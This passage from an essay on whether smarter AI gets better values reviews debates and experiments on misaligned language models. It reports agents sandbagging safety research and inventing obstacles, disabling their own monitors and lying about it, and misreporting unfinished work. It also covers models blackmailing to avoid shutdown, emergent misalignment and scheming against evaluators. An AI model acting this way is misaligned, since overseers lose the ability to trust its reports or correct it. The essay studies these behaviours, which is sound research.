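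The wager resembles Omnizoid's, and the equation shows that it proves little, because it leaves open whether *b* is greater than *n*. To conclude that it is, the young Yudkowsky relied on the machine to act on whatever meaning it found.

On 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky sent a mailing list a message titled *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. He wrote that he was still sure superintelligences, which he called "Powers", would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking us apart for spare atoms, since simple efficiency might require it. He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the entire human race, and he asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. His commitment to the Singularity, the moment when events pass beyond human understanding, hardly depended on whether the chances of these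 outcomes were 0 or 90 percent.

In a mailing-list reply in early 2001, *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, he wrote that he had moved his "default assumption" from objective morality to Friendly AI, his name for a machine whose makers deliberately give it good values. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* traces his old error to the word "should". He had imagined it as a pure force that would bind any mind that discovered it, and had assumed without noticing that this force was what people mean by "right". Even if some argument could compel every possible mind, it might compel them to do something that no human would call right.

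## What goals training gives a machine

Friendly AI requires giving a machine good values, but the developers of today's language models can't write values in directly. They train a model until it behaves well enough to release, and the model acquires dispositions that nobody chose one by one. Aaronson and Barak find some reassurance in this process, while the pessimists find it alarming.

### From predicting text to pleasing raters

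A language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it processes human writing and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error, or loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50 percent and 0.11 if it was 90 percent. An algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly in whatever direction would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict human writing well, the model has to learn a lot about people. If a novel breaks off just after a widow finds a forged will, a model that can infer what she now suspects will better predict the next sentence.

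A model at this stage will continue a ransom note as readily as a sermon. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of a helpful assistant answering questions, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries replies and the algorithm makes the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings may come from people, from a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs. Developers also reward behaviour that fits a written specification. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that another AI usually grades the behaviour against the specification.

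A common version of reinforcement learning penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier habits. If a reply *y* had probability π₀(*y*) beforehand and earns a reward *r*(*y*), the ideal result of the training is a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a user shows the model a bad poem, and the raters like flattery a little better than honest criticism.

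| Reply | Reward | Before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 1 | 60% | 41% | 21% |
| Flattery | 2 | 30% | 56% | 78% |
| Insult | 0 | 10% | 3% | under 1% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern explains why people can draw opposite conclusions from the same training. The model learned all three replies from human writing, and the rewards changed only how often it gives each. But the developers presumably wanted a helpful model and got one that flatters, and weakening the penalty made the flattery worse.

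### Which goal belongs to the model

Aaronson offers two candidates for ChatGPT's goal, predicting the next token and being friendly, and each describes something real about the system. Pretraining selects for accurate prediction, much as evolution selected people for leaving descendants. But a chatbot doesn't try to make the world easier to predict, which it could do by steering every conversation towards reciting the alphabet. "Friendly" describes how ChatGPT usually behaves but doesn't explain why it behaves that way.

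In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a question about the model's goals is mostly about the Assistant's goals, just as a question about what Hamlet wants is about the prince rather than the play.

For everyday requests, it hardly matters whether you describe the model as a friendly character or as a system that has learned to collect approval. But the two might do very different things in a situation unlike any in the model's training.

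### Learning facts and values together

Aaronson expects superintelligences to resemble GPT, and to learn about the world and about what they ought to do in it "as part of the same package". By contrast, the programmers of a chess program such as Stockfish could reverse the rule that scores positions, and it would then play just as skilfully to lose. A language model has no such line of code to reverse. It learned that arsenic kills from the same detective novels in which people mourn the victim and despise the poisoner, so it would be odd if it had learned this fact without absorbing the disapproval of poisoning.

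This is persuasive about what a model knows, but it is less clear whether the model also acquires any motivation to act on that knowledge. Chatbots have encouraged users' delusions over long conversations, although the same models readily agree, when asked in general terms, that doing this is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this case in the online supplement to their book, under *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* The chatbots resemble the pharmacist who lectures on ethics and goes on diluting the drugs. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there might be a more innocent explanation, since a model could lose track of what it knows six hours into a conversation.

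Training also corrects beliefs more thoroughly than goals. A false belief raises the loss whenever it spoils a prediction, but a bad goal is penalized only when it leads to a reply that the raters mark down. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, compares a model that aims to be helpful with one that aims to make people say it is helpful. The two aims fit the training data equally well, and Yudkowsky and Soares think current models are learning the second.

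Christopher, the commenter who brought up Stockfish, told Aaronson that it would take "a great mathematical coincidence" for the orthogonality thesis to fail in machine learning. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Christopher saw no reason for that bias to favour morality, and thought ChatGPT does so only because its developers trained it to.

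Aaronson could reply that no coincidence is needed if the morality is in the training data. That seems right, but it changes what the package claim supports. If decent goals come from human writing and the developers' choice of rewards, then greater intelligence doesn't produce them, and machines could turn out well even if the practical form of the orthogonality thesis is true of them. Aaronson would then have a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on rejecting the thesis.

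### Barak's two objections

Barak disagreed with the pessimists in his comment under Aaronson's post. He saw no reason to expect a superintelligence to pursue one goal single-mindedly, since even today's much less intelligent systems don't. He added that if AIs did stick to maximizing whatever objective their makers gave them, the risk would be easier to reduce.

MIRI agrees that machines won't stick to the goal they're given, and considers this the central problem. It distinguishes outer alignment, choosing the right goal for a machine, from inner alignment, getting the machine to have that goal. In stories about genies, people make a foolish wish and get exactly what they asked for. MIRI thinks developers are nowhere near that point, because they can't yet get a machine to adopt the goal they choose.

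The other objection concerned the pessimists' worry that a machine might deceive people by behaving perfectly until it was strong enough to take over. Barak replied that modern AIs can't do anything perfectly. More than a decade after their breakthrough in labelling photographs, neural networks still made embarrassing mistakes at it. He argued that a system that fails at simple tasks after training on enormous amounts of data won't come anywhere near 100 percent success at deceiving people.

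Some arithmetic makes this look very strong. If a scheming model gives itself away on one occasion in a thousand, the chance that it gets through a thousand occasions without a slip is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For ten thousand occasions the chance is about 0.005 percent, and companies use their models far more often than that.

But the calculation assumes that every occasion independently tests the model's ability to lie. An accountant who plans to embezzle next year has nothing to hide in this year's books, and a model that is waiting for an opportunity can mostly just do its work. MIRI says that even fairly unintelligent people can manage to act nice until they have a chance to seize power. A slip also matters only if it alarms somebody. MIRI expects the first AIs that plot against their evaluators to do it badly, and worries that some observers will therefore conclude that there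 is nothing to fear.

### Barak's later position

Barak now works on OpenAI's alignment team and teaches at Harvard. In his later essays he keeps the substance of both objections but sounds more worried, and his reasons for hope are quite unlike Aaronson's.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that AI safety will not be solved on its own. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in every 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut the death rate per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold. He doesn't think AI developers have 50 years. He expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so that lessons from today's models will still apply.

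In the same essay, Barak rejects the goal of making AI love humanity. He wants "robust reasonable compliance", meaning that a machine follows the letter of a detailed specification where it is clear, and otherwise does what a jury of ordinary people would consider reasonable. It should do this even when someone is trying to trick it, which he says nobody yet knows how to achieve. He doesn't want a machine that uses philosophy to conclude that a benevolent AI dictatorship would be best for us. He also doesn't want it to imitate ethicists, because he has seen no evidence at Harvard that they are better than computer scientists at moral questions. He accepts that such a machine could never be like John Brown, the militant American abolitionist whose moral views were in the minority in his time. Aaronson hopes for a machine that learns enough moral philosophy to question its directive, but Barak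 would count that questioning as a failure if the directive was clear.

Barak also accepts that someone could write a specification telling a machine to do maximum harm. A highly capable machine would then have terrible goals because somebody had asked for them, which is hard to distinguish from what the orthogonality thesis claims. He is optimistic instead because he believes humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. His example is Kim Jong Un, whom he considers one of the most misaligned people who ever lived, and who has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs.

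Barak returned to his argument about imperfect deception in September 2025, in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He finds Yudkowsky and Soares's outlook too "binary". They distinguish sharply between machines that people craft and machines that people grow, but he points out that Microsoft Windows has also grown over decades, to tens of millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands, and people can still use it and shape it. They draw another sharp line between the time before an AI could kill us and the time after, while Barak expects a long, continuous transition with many chances to learn.

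Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in their supplement, in a passage that a commenter under the non-review quoted at length. Suppose you want to know whether your co-worker Bob would be a good dictator of your country, so you first make him the mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could beat him up, so you learn little about what he would do with an army. Barak replied that there will be many generations of Bobs, rising from intern to manager to mayor, and that for the deception to work, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while doing nothing else perfectly. He thought people were much more likely to see failures of growing size, though he allowed that they might explain these away, having "had many shots and missed them all". He also granted that if all the widely used models turned malicious at once, they might cause an extinction-level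 event.

Another commenter suggested that the warnings might not come if every scheming model above some level of ability could hide reliably, and taking over the world required a much higher level. Researchers could then catch and study only the less able schemers, and would have to hope that their remedies also worked on the others. The schemers would have to be patient, and perhaps willing to let a later model act for them. Barak doubts that any generation of models would develop hidden goals and then wait for its successors to act on them. He expects the tendency to scheme to change gradually from one generation to the next, so that people could observe it in time.

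In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he writes that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. He says perhaps the most important good news so far is the absence of very significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use models to monitor other models. He warns that if models did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. In his 2023 comment, he had presented near-perfect deception as something AIs would not achieve. By 2026 he was treating scheming as something to keep measuring, since its absence might not last.

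Six months later Pachocki reported that one check OpenAI relies on heavily, reading the reasoning its models write out before they act, was already becoming less dependable. He says this is partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can now do more without writing anything out.

### A tangle of strange drives

The pessimists can accept Barak's first objection and keep their conclusion. Yudkowsky had already told Aaronson that a weird and complicated set of aims that left out goodness would be as dangerous as the aim of making paperclips. Elsewhere in their supplement, in a part on why an AI might not pursue what its makers trained it to pursue, he and Soares explain how training might produce such a set.

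Suppose you train a robot to paint your barn red. It might come to like bright colours, smooth movements or your approving looks, and would most likely end up with a mixture of these preferences. Every mixture that gets the barn painted earns the same reward, so training can't select among them. The good behaviour results from a balance among the preferences, and that balance depends on the robot's circumstances and intelligence. A much smarter robot might find that it could get more bright colour, or more approving looks, without painting any barns.

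Yudkowsky and Soares support the analogy with evolution by citing an online poll of more than 1,500 people. About 49 percent said they would not pay a shady superbeing one dollar to put one of their own chromosomes into each of a million other people's children, which is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll very seriously, and respondents might well have distrusted the superbeing. Paul Christiano has suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. Breeders watch how their animals turn out and choose the next generation accordingly, and people bred for friendliness in this way would quite likely be friendly, at least within the current range of human abilities.

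MIRI's own example is a tiger trained not to eat people. The tiger has learned that certain acts bring the whip, but it hasn't come to care whether its trainer lives, and if nobody feeds it, it may get hungry enough to attack anyway. A slightly cleverer tiger would realize that killing the trainer also gets rid of the whip. The example assumes that a machine, like a tiger, starts with appetites that its trainer can only suppress. The optimists deny this, because a language model has no appetites before training begins.

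The argument that strange drives would be deadly also depends on instrumental convergence. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that very smart machines would rearrange the world for their own purposes and "we die as a side effect". Good-sounding drives might not protect us either. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. Aaronson had hoped that a machine with wisdom among its goals would spare us. If wisdom means only knowing a great deal, their argument applies to it too, so his hope depends on wisdom including some concern for people.

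### Alien or human-like

Both camps cite chatbots that talk as if they were human. Claude once told Anthropic's employees that it would deliver snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie". Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the work by Marks and colleagues, mentions this to show how human AI assistants can seem. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a chatbot that described a holiday with its ex-wife as a sign that AIs have strikingly inhuman minds. The content of both remarks is human, but no sane person would say such things falsely and for no reason. There is much better evidence that what models have learned to say is human-like than that whatever makes them say it is.

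Marks and colleagues think human psychology is a useful guide to the Assistant's behaviour, and they recommend adding stories of admirable AIs to the training data. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model playing a grizzled sea captain doesn't become one, so a model playing a kind assistant needn't be kind. That is true of an actor, who has a life outside the role, but it is harder to say what such a life would be for a language model. Marks and colleagues could reply that when a model is always playing one character, and that character makes all the decisions, the character's values are the ones that count.

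Pachocki says we can't assume that a machine will extend human principles to new cases as a person would. He sees a weakness in each of the two main ways to train values. The first, rewarding good conduct, works well on average but may not carry over to situations the training didn't cover. In one incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that plainly violated the spirit of what they had learned. The second, which Marks and colleagues propose, draws on the decent characters in human writing. Pachocki warns that if developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult tasks, it can learn to use decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. People do this too, so making a model human-like doesn't necessarily prevent it.

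The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions how much it matters whether a machine's drives are human-like. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he takes seriously the worry that alien drives could lead to catastrophe, but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He compares language models to programs that classify images. Someone who alters a picture of a gorilla in just the right way can make such a program label it a school bus. No person would make that mistake, so the program processes images in an alien way, yet it classifies most new pictures correctly. Carlsmith argues that anyone who predicts extinction because a machine is strange must also show that it will go wrong in the situations that matter, and in a way that involves seizing power.

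In the older argument for doom, a machine becomes dictator of the universe and pursues its values to the limit, so a small error in those values might ruin everything. Carlsmith replies that we should instead build machines that follow instructions safely and don't resist correction, and he knows of no comparable argument that a small error would make these dangerous. For example, two people can have slightly different ideas of honesty and both be safe to deal with.

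Carlsmith recognizes a weakness in the comparison with image classifiers. A classifier takes the pictures it is given, but a planning machine searches through enormous numbers of possible actions, and a thorough search may find exactly the cases where its ethical constraints fail. He hopes a machine could refuse certain kinds of act, as an honest person refuses to lie, without trying to maximize anything. He also thinks developers should avoid making a machine more intelligent at the same time as they give it more power. If you had come to trust a simulated human brain, you wouldn't put it in charge of something important on the day you gave it an untested drug to make it cleverer.

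Carlsmith thinks human concepts may well shape machines' motives more than the comparison with evolution suggests. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them aim at it directly, but a language model has learned the concept of goodness from millions of examples and might come to aim at goodness. He doesn't find this wholly comforting, because a person would have good reasons to object if a company copied them thousands of times, retrained them at will and switched them off when convenient, and a machine that had learned its character from people might object too.

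## What experiments on language models show about ability and values

Aaronson's evidence about education came entirely from people, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Language models provide another kind of evidence. They vary enormously in ability, researchers can ask them all the same questions, and they are much more like the machines the argument is about than schoolchildren are. If greater intelligence tends to bring better goals, comparing weak models with strong ones should show it.

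The existence form of the thesis needs no such comparison. A small program trained to drive a simulated taxi will learn to run over pedestrians if it isn't penalized for hitting them. The relevant experiments are on models that learned from human writing, because Aaronson expects people to build minds of that kind.

The results of these experiments depend heavily on whether they measure what a language model knows, says or does. A model may know what is right without saying it, or say it without acting on it, just as a used-car dealer may tell a journalist that it is wrong to hide a cracked engine block and then hide one from a customer. A good result on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence about the others. Here, a model "knows" what is right if it gives the right answer when nothing in the question pushes it towards a wrong one.

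### Whether more capable models behave better

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran 26 chat models through twelve tests of abilities such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and combined each model's results into a single score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on each test meant to measure safety. A correlation of 1 means that the ability score and the safety test put the models in the same order, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

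The abler models knew more about ethics. On ETHICS, which tests whether models can recognize moral considerations in everyday situations, the correlation between ability and score was 0.82, about the same as between SAT and ACT mathematics scores. This fits davidad's view that recent models have grasped what it means to be good, but the test only measures what they can recognize. The abler models were also more sycophantic, meaning that they were more likely to repeat the answer the user preferred. The correlation between ability and avoiding sycophancy was −0.67. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of choose-your-own-adventure games that measures harm and power-seeking, the correlation was −0.50, although the models' scores didn't differ much.

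Ren and colleagues list "Smarter AIs will be more moral" among arguments that sound plausible but need checking. They suggest interpreting their results through a distinction between moral knowledge and moral conduct, but they are just as wary of this distinction and tell readers not to trust it without measuring.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same group, tests whether what a model says matches what it knows. The researchers first put each model under pressure to state something false, for instance while writing a press statement. To establish what the model believed, they then asked it neutral questions about the same fact, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, training computation had a correlation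 of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Among ten leading models, the share of cases in which the model lied ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Models that had lied tended to admit it when the researchers asked them afterwards.

Some of this may be obedience, since a larger model is better at working out what response a prompt is meant to produce, and these prompts are meant to produce a falsehood. Even so, if a model lies whenever its instructions favour lying, its honesty depends on the person instructing it.

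Tests of conduct give less consistent results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, had models make 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among 21 models, those that knew more science and general facts tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation shrank to −0.16 when the comparison was extended to 40 models, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the true relationship may not have changed. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85 percent of its decisions and o3-mini in 1 percent, and models of similar ability from different companies could differ greatly. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability.

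| Test | What it measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowing what is right | 0.82 |
| MASK accuracy | Knowing the facts | 0.87 (with training computation) |
| MASK honesty | Saying what it knows | −0.60 (with training computation) |
| Sycophancy | Saying what it knows | −0.67 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Acting well in games | −0.50 |
| Blackmail and leaking | Acting well in fictional scenarios | −0.44, then −0.16 |
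| PropensityBench | Avoiding dangerous actions | 0.10 |

If we treat a correlation as the cosine of an angle, as in the worked example about the Pretty Large Angle Thesis, 0.10 is about 84 degrees. The angle for conduct would have to be smaller than that to reassure Aaronson much, and in several of these tests it is above 90. But none of the tests isolates the effect of intelligence. Companies also train their models to be safe, and some try harder than others, so intelligence could improve or worsen conduct even where the correlation is near zero. The results are still awkward for Aaronson, because companies presumably put more safety work into their newest and strongest models. If ability also improved conduct, the two effects together should produce a clear positive correlation.

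Within single families of models, large gains in capability have also come with little or no improvement in resisting sycophancy or avoiding harm. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, released eleven months later. The newer model's score on a graduate-level science test rose from 62 to 92 percent, while its average score for resisting sycophancy went from 1.43 to 1.42. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models apply human rights to people's actual lives, includes more recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Two stronger Gemini models scored about 0.6 points higher than a weaker one on capability and at most 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

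Some results do favor the doubters. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports that making small models better at reasoning makes them less truthful, but that above a critical size reasoning and truthfulness improve together. This would support the view that intelligence and virtue eventually converge, if truthfulness here means honesty. It may not, because a model can score well on many truthfulness tests just by knowing more, which is why the MASK researchers built their own test.

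Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether "alignment" in general gets easier or harder as models grow. Earlier studies found that larger models are better at judging how confident to be, and that models start to correct their own moral lapses at around 22 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Other studies found that larger models are more sycophantic and easier to corrupt with poisoned training data. Canale therefore treats each risk separately, writing the effort needed to bring it down to a fixed level as

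B(*N*) = *a* × *N*^α,

where *N* is the size of the model. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model does. In a pilot on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky attitudes that the models expressed. A model ten times as large would then need slightly less work on its false answers and about three times as much on its attitudes. For sycophancy α was 0.89, too close to 1 for Canale to draw a conclusion. These numbers are fairly encouraging for developers. They don't help the Pretty Large Angle Thesis much, because they describe how hard people have to work to improve a model, and a model whose intelligence improved its values would need less work as it grew.

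### What larger models prefer

A model could behave badly now and then without having anything worth calling a goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and put pairs to each model in both orders. They then tried to find a set of utilities, or scores, that would reproduce its choices. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

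Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))).

If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of one half, the model should choose the first 84 percent of the time. A model that answered at random would have about the same average utility for every outcome, so those utilities would predict its choices no better than chance.

The scores predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences. The largest had them in under 1 percent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the quarter that coin tosses would produce. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their own top-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. Geraschenko had wondered why intelligence should rule out circular preferences and nothing else. Training larger models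 does seem to remove circular preferences, at least from the models' answers.

More capable models liked coercive power less and had preferences more like one another's, both roughly as Aaronson would predict. But GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed later, as the argument about Gandhi's pill predicts for any agent with settled goals. Mazeika and colleagues point out, however, that these results don't show models actively resisting a change.

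The researchers' best guess is that the preferences converge because the models are trained on much the same text. If so, Aaronson can't take the convergence as a sign that intelligence leads minds to the same values, and a future model trained mostly on something other than human writing might end up with different ones. The experiment also measures forced choices between "A" and "B". No lives depended on the answers, and a model with no preference between Japan and America still had to pick one.

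### A bundle of traits that can flip

Aaronson expects a model to learn facts and values together. The best evidence about what models learn together comes from an accidental finding. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes how Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. The model wrote bad code, as the researchers expected, but when asked about other things, it sometimes praised Nazi ideology or said that AIs should enslave humanity. On a set of selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

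In control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Since the insecure code was identical, this suggests the model was responding to what the code implied about someone who would give it to an unsuspecting customer. Sequences of numbers can carry a similar implication. The researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained GPT-4o on the results without the instruction. The sequences featured numbers like 666 and 911, and GPT-4o again gave malicious answers, especially when the questions resembled the training data in form.

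Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same thing with bad advice. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ways to make money quickly, and it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They also used a tool that breaks the network's activity into about two million features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down in a corrupted model reduced the malice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar with four openly available models. Turning up a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They then searched a million web pages for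 text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination.

Both sides can use these results. Careless programming came with admiration for Hitler, apparently because the two belong to the same sort of character in human writing. If goals and skills combined freely, there would be no reason for this connection. Good traits seem to belong together too, so developers who get a model to be honest and careful in the cases they can check may also get a good deal of decency in the cases they can't. This is close to what Aaronson meant by a package, and a pessimist who imagines goals as arbitrary, independent settings would need to explain the connection.

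But the same model can also take on the opposite combination of traits. Training on 6,000 examples, a tiny amount beside the trillions of tokens GPT-4o had already learned from, was enough to turn it against people. The toxic persona feature looks uncomfortably like the line of code that programmers could reverse to make Stockfish play to lose, though the comparison isn't exact. The researchers discarded incoherent answers, so the malicious ones show that the model could still write coherently, but not that its other skills were unchanged.

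The effect was nearly absent in weaker models but appeared in about 50 percent of answers from GPT-4.1, then the most recent model that Betley and colleagues had tested. A replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), found that larger open models were more susceptible, as were models that had been better behaved to begin with. Perhaps more capable models are quicker to infer what kind of character would write such code, and then imitate it. If so, intelligence does affect values, but by making a model better at becoming whatever its training suggests.

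What models say also differs from what they do in these experiments. Models made misaligned by training on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests, even though they volunteer harmful advice to people who didn't ask for it. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained one model on six kinds of bad example, such as risky financial advice. Some of the resulting harmful models described themselves as misaligned, but others identified themselves as aligned AI systems. Asking the latter about their values would not show a developer that they were harmful.

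Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the measured misalignment from a corrupted model with about 200 harmless examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a less complete repair, in which researchers retrained a corrupted GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The retrained model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions only 0.1 percent of the time, but when a prompt resembled the original coding data, it still gave a substantial number of them on two of the eight questions. Misalignment could therefore persist in the situations most like the original training without showing up on the usual test.

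All of these models were easy to catch once somebody asked the right question, because they behaved like stereotypical villains. A model that had learned a subtler bad character, such as a loyal official who quietly buries inconvenient reports, might pass the same tests.

### How far taught values spread

If training on a few thousand bad examples can worsen a model's character as a whole, training on a similar number of good ones might improve it. Anthropic had reason to try this because its researchers reported in 2025 that models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this behaviour to study which kinds of training carry over to new situations.

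Training the model on situations very like the test reduced the blackmail but didn't improve the model's results on separate audits. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour worked better. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a short account of the work, gives the figures. Training on good responses cut the rate of blackmail from 22 percent to 15, and training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included cut it to 3. A set of conversations in which the model advised people facing dilemmas of their own worked as well as a set of imitation test cases 28 times as large. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, though they were unrelated to the test scenarios.

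I think this is the best experimental support for Aaronson in the dispute. His argument from education was about people and might not have applied to machines, but here a machine learned some ethics and behaved better in situations it hadn't studied. Unlike the pharmacist who diluted drugs, it acted on what it knew. Still, Anthropic chose the lessons, so this experiment, like the ones on students and meat, doesn't show what values the model would have developed on its own.

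Other developers could choose to teach a model different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents discussing their specification to read between pretraining and fine-tuning, a method they call model spec midtraining. Two models given identical fine-tuning can then end up with different values, depending on which specification they read about. The method substantially reduced misbehaviour in the agentic dilemmas. The result also suggests that a model generalizes from its training according to whatever explanation it has been given, and it gives no reason to think that the explanation must be a decent one.

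OpenAI tried a related idea in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* and mostly failed. Researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AIs. The model behaved worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after it was trained to reason. In more realistic conversations and tasks, it made little difference whether the training documents were about aligned or misaligned AIs. OpenAI calls these results early and leaves open that other versions might work. The findings don't flatly contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic used different documents, which gave principles and reasons.

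The experiments do suggest that nobody can yet predict how far the effects of training will spread. Anthropic's own researchers have become more cautious. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in the interpretability team's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Worryingly, bad behavior has spread further in at least some experiments on emergent misalignment, where training a model to be careless in one narrow area made it behave badly in general. This difference may be an accident of which experiments people have run, since the bad behavior also failed to spread in many of the weaker models.

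### What capable agents did in 2026

Most of the tests so far used invented scenarios. By 2026 companies were running models as agents that worked for hours with access to real computers, and the agents' behavior is more direct evidence of what models do.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes agents that play down problems in their own work and write reports persuading reviewers that they have finished something they haven't, sometimes even when the reviewer has been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. When these agents appointed other AIs to review them, they sometimes worded the instructions in a way that produced gentler reviews. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies of leading models from several developers that sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified labels that people were relying on to monitor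 AI. None of this requires a strange goal. It looks more like the behavior of an agent that is rewarded for getting its work approved.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October 2026 (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Later that month it described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them, one of which then falsely denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent about finishing their work, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The denial matters more than the persistence, because an agent that had simply misunderstood its permissions would have had no need to lie about using them.

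OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, describes how GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's most capable models, would abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when it was doing safety research. After noticing this, staff gave it matched programming tasks, describing the work either as making AI more capable or as safety research. It completed about 16 percent of the graded items under the capability description and about 10 percent under the safety description. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

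The drop went along with ethical doubts about the work. Some of the doubts were reasonable. Some safety research teaches a model to evade monitors so that researchers can study how it does so, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right. Aaronson expected a machine that knew enough moral philosophy to question its directive, and GPT-6 Astra may have done so. If it did, it acted on its conclusion without telling anybody, including the people who had to decide whether to trust its results.

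That would mean values were affecting conduct, which never happens in the pessimists' paperclip maximizer example. But it shouldn't reassure anybody, because a conscientious objector and a saboteur can do the same poor work, and only the objector's willingness to speak up distinguishes them. OpenAI also didn't find the exact cause. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, so the training may have rewarded it, and the ethical language could be a rationalization of the kind Pachocki warned about.

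### From present models to a superintelligence

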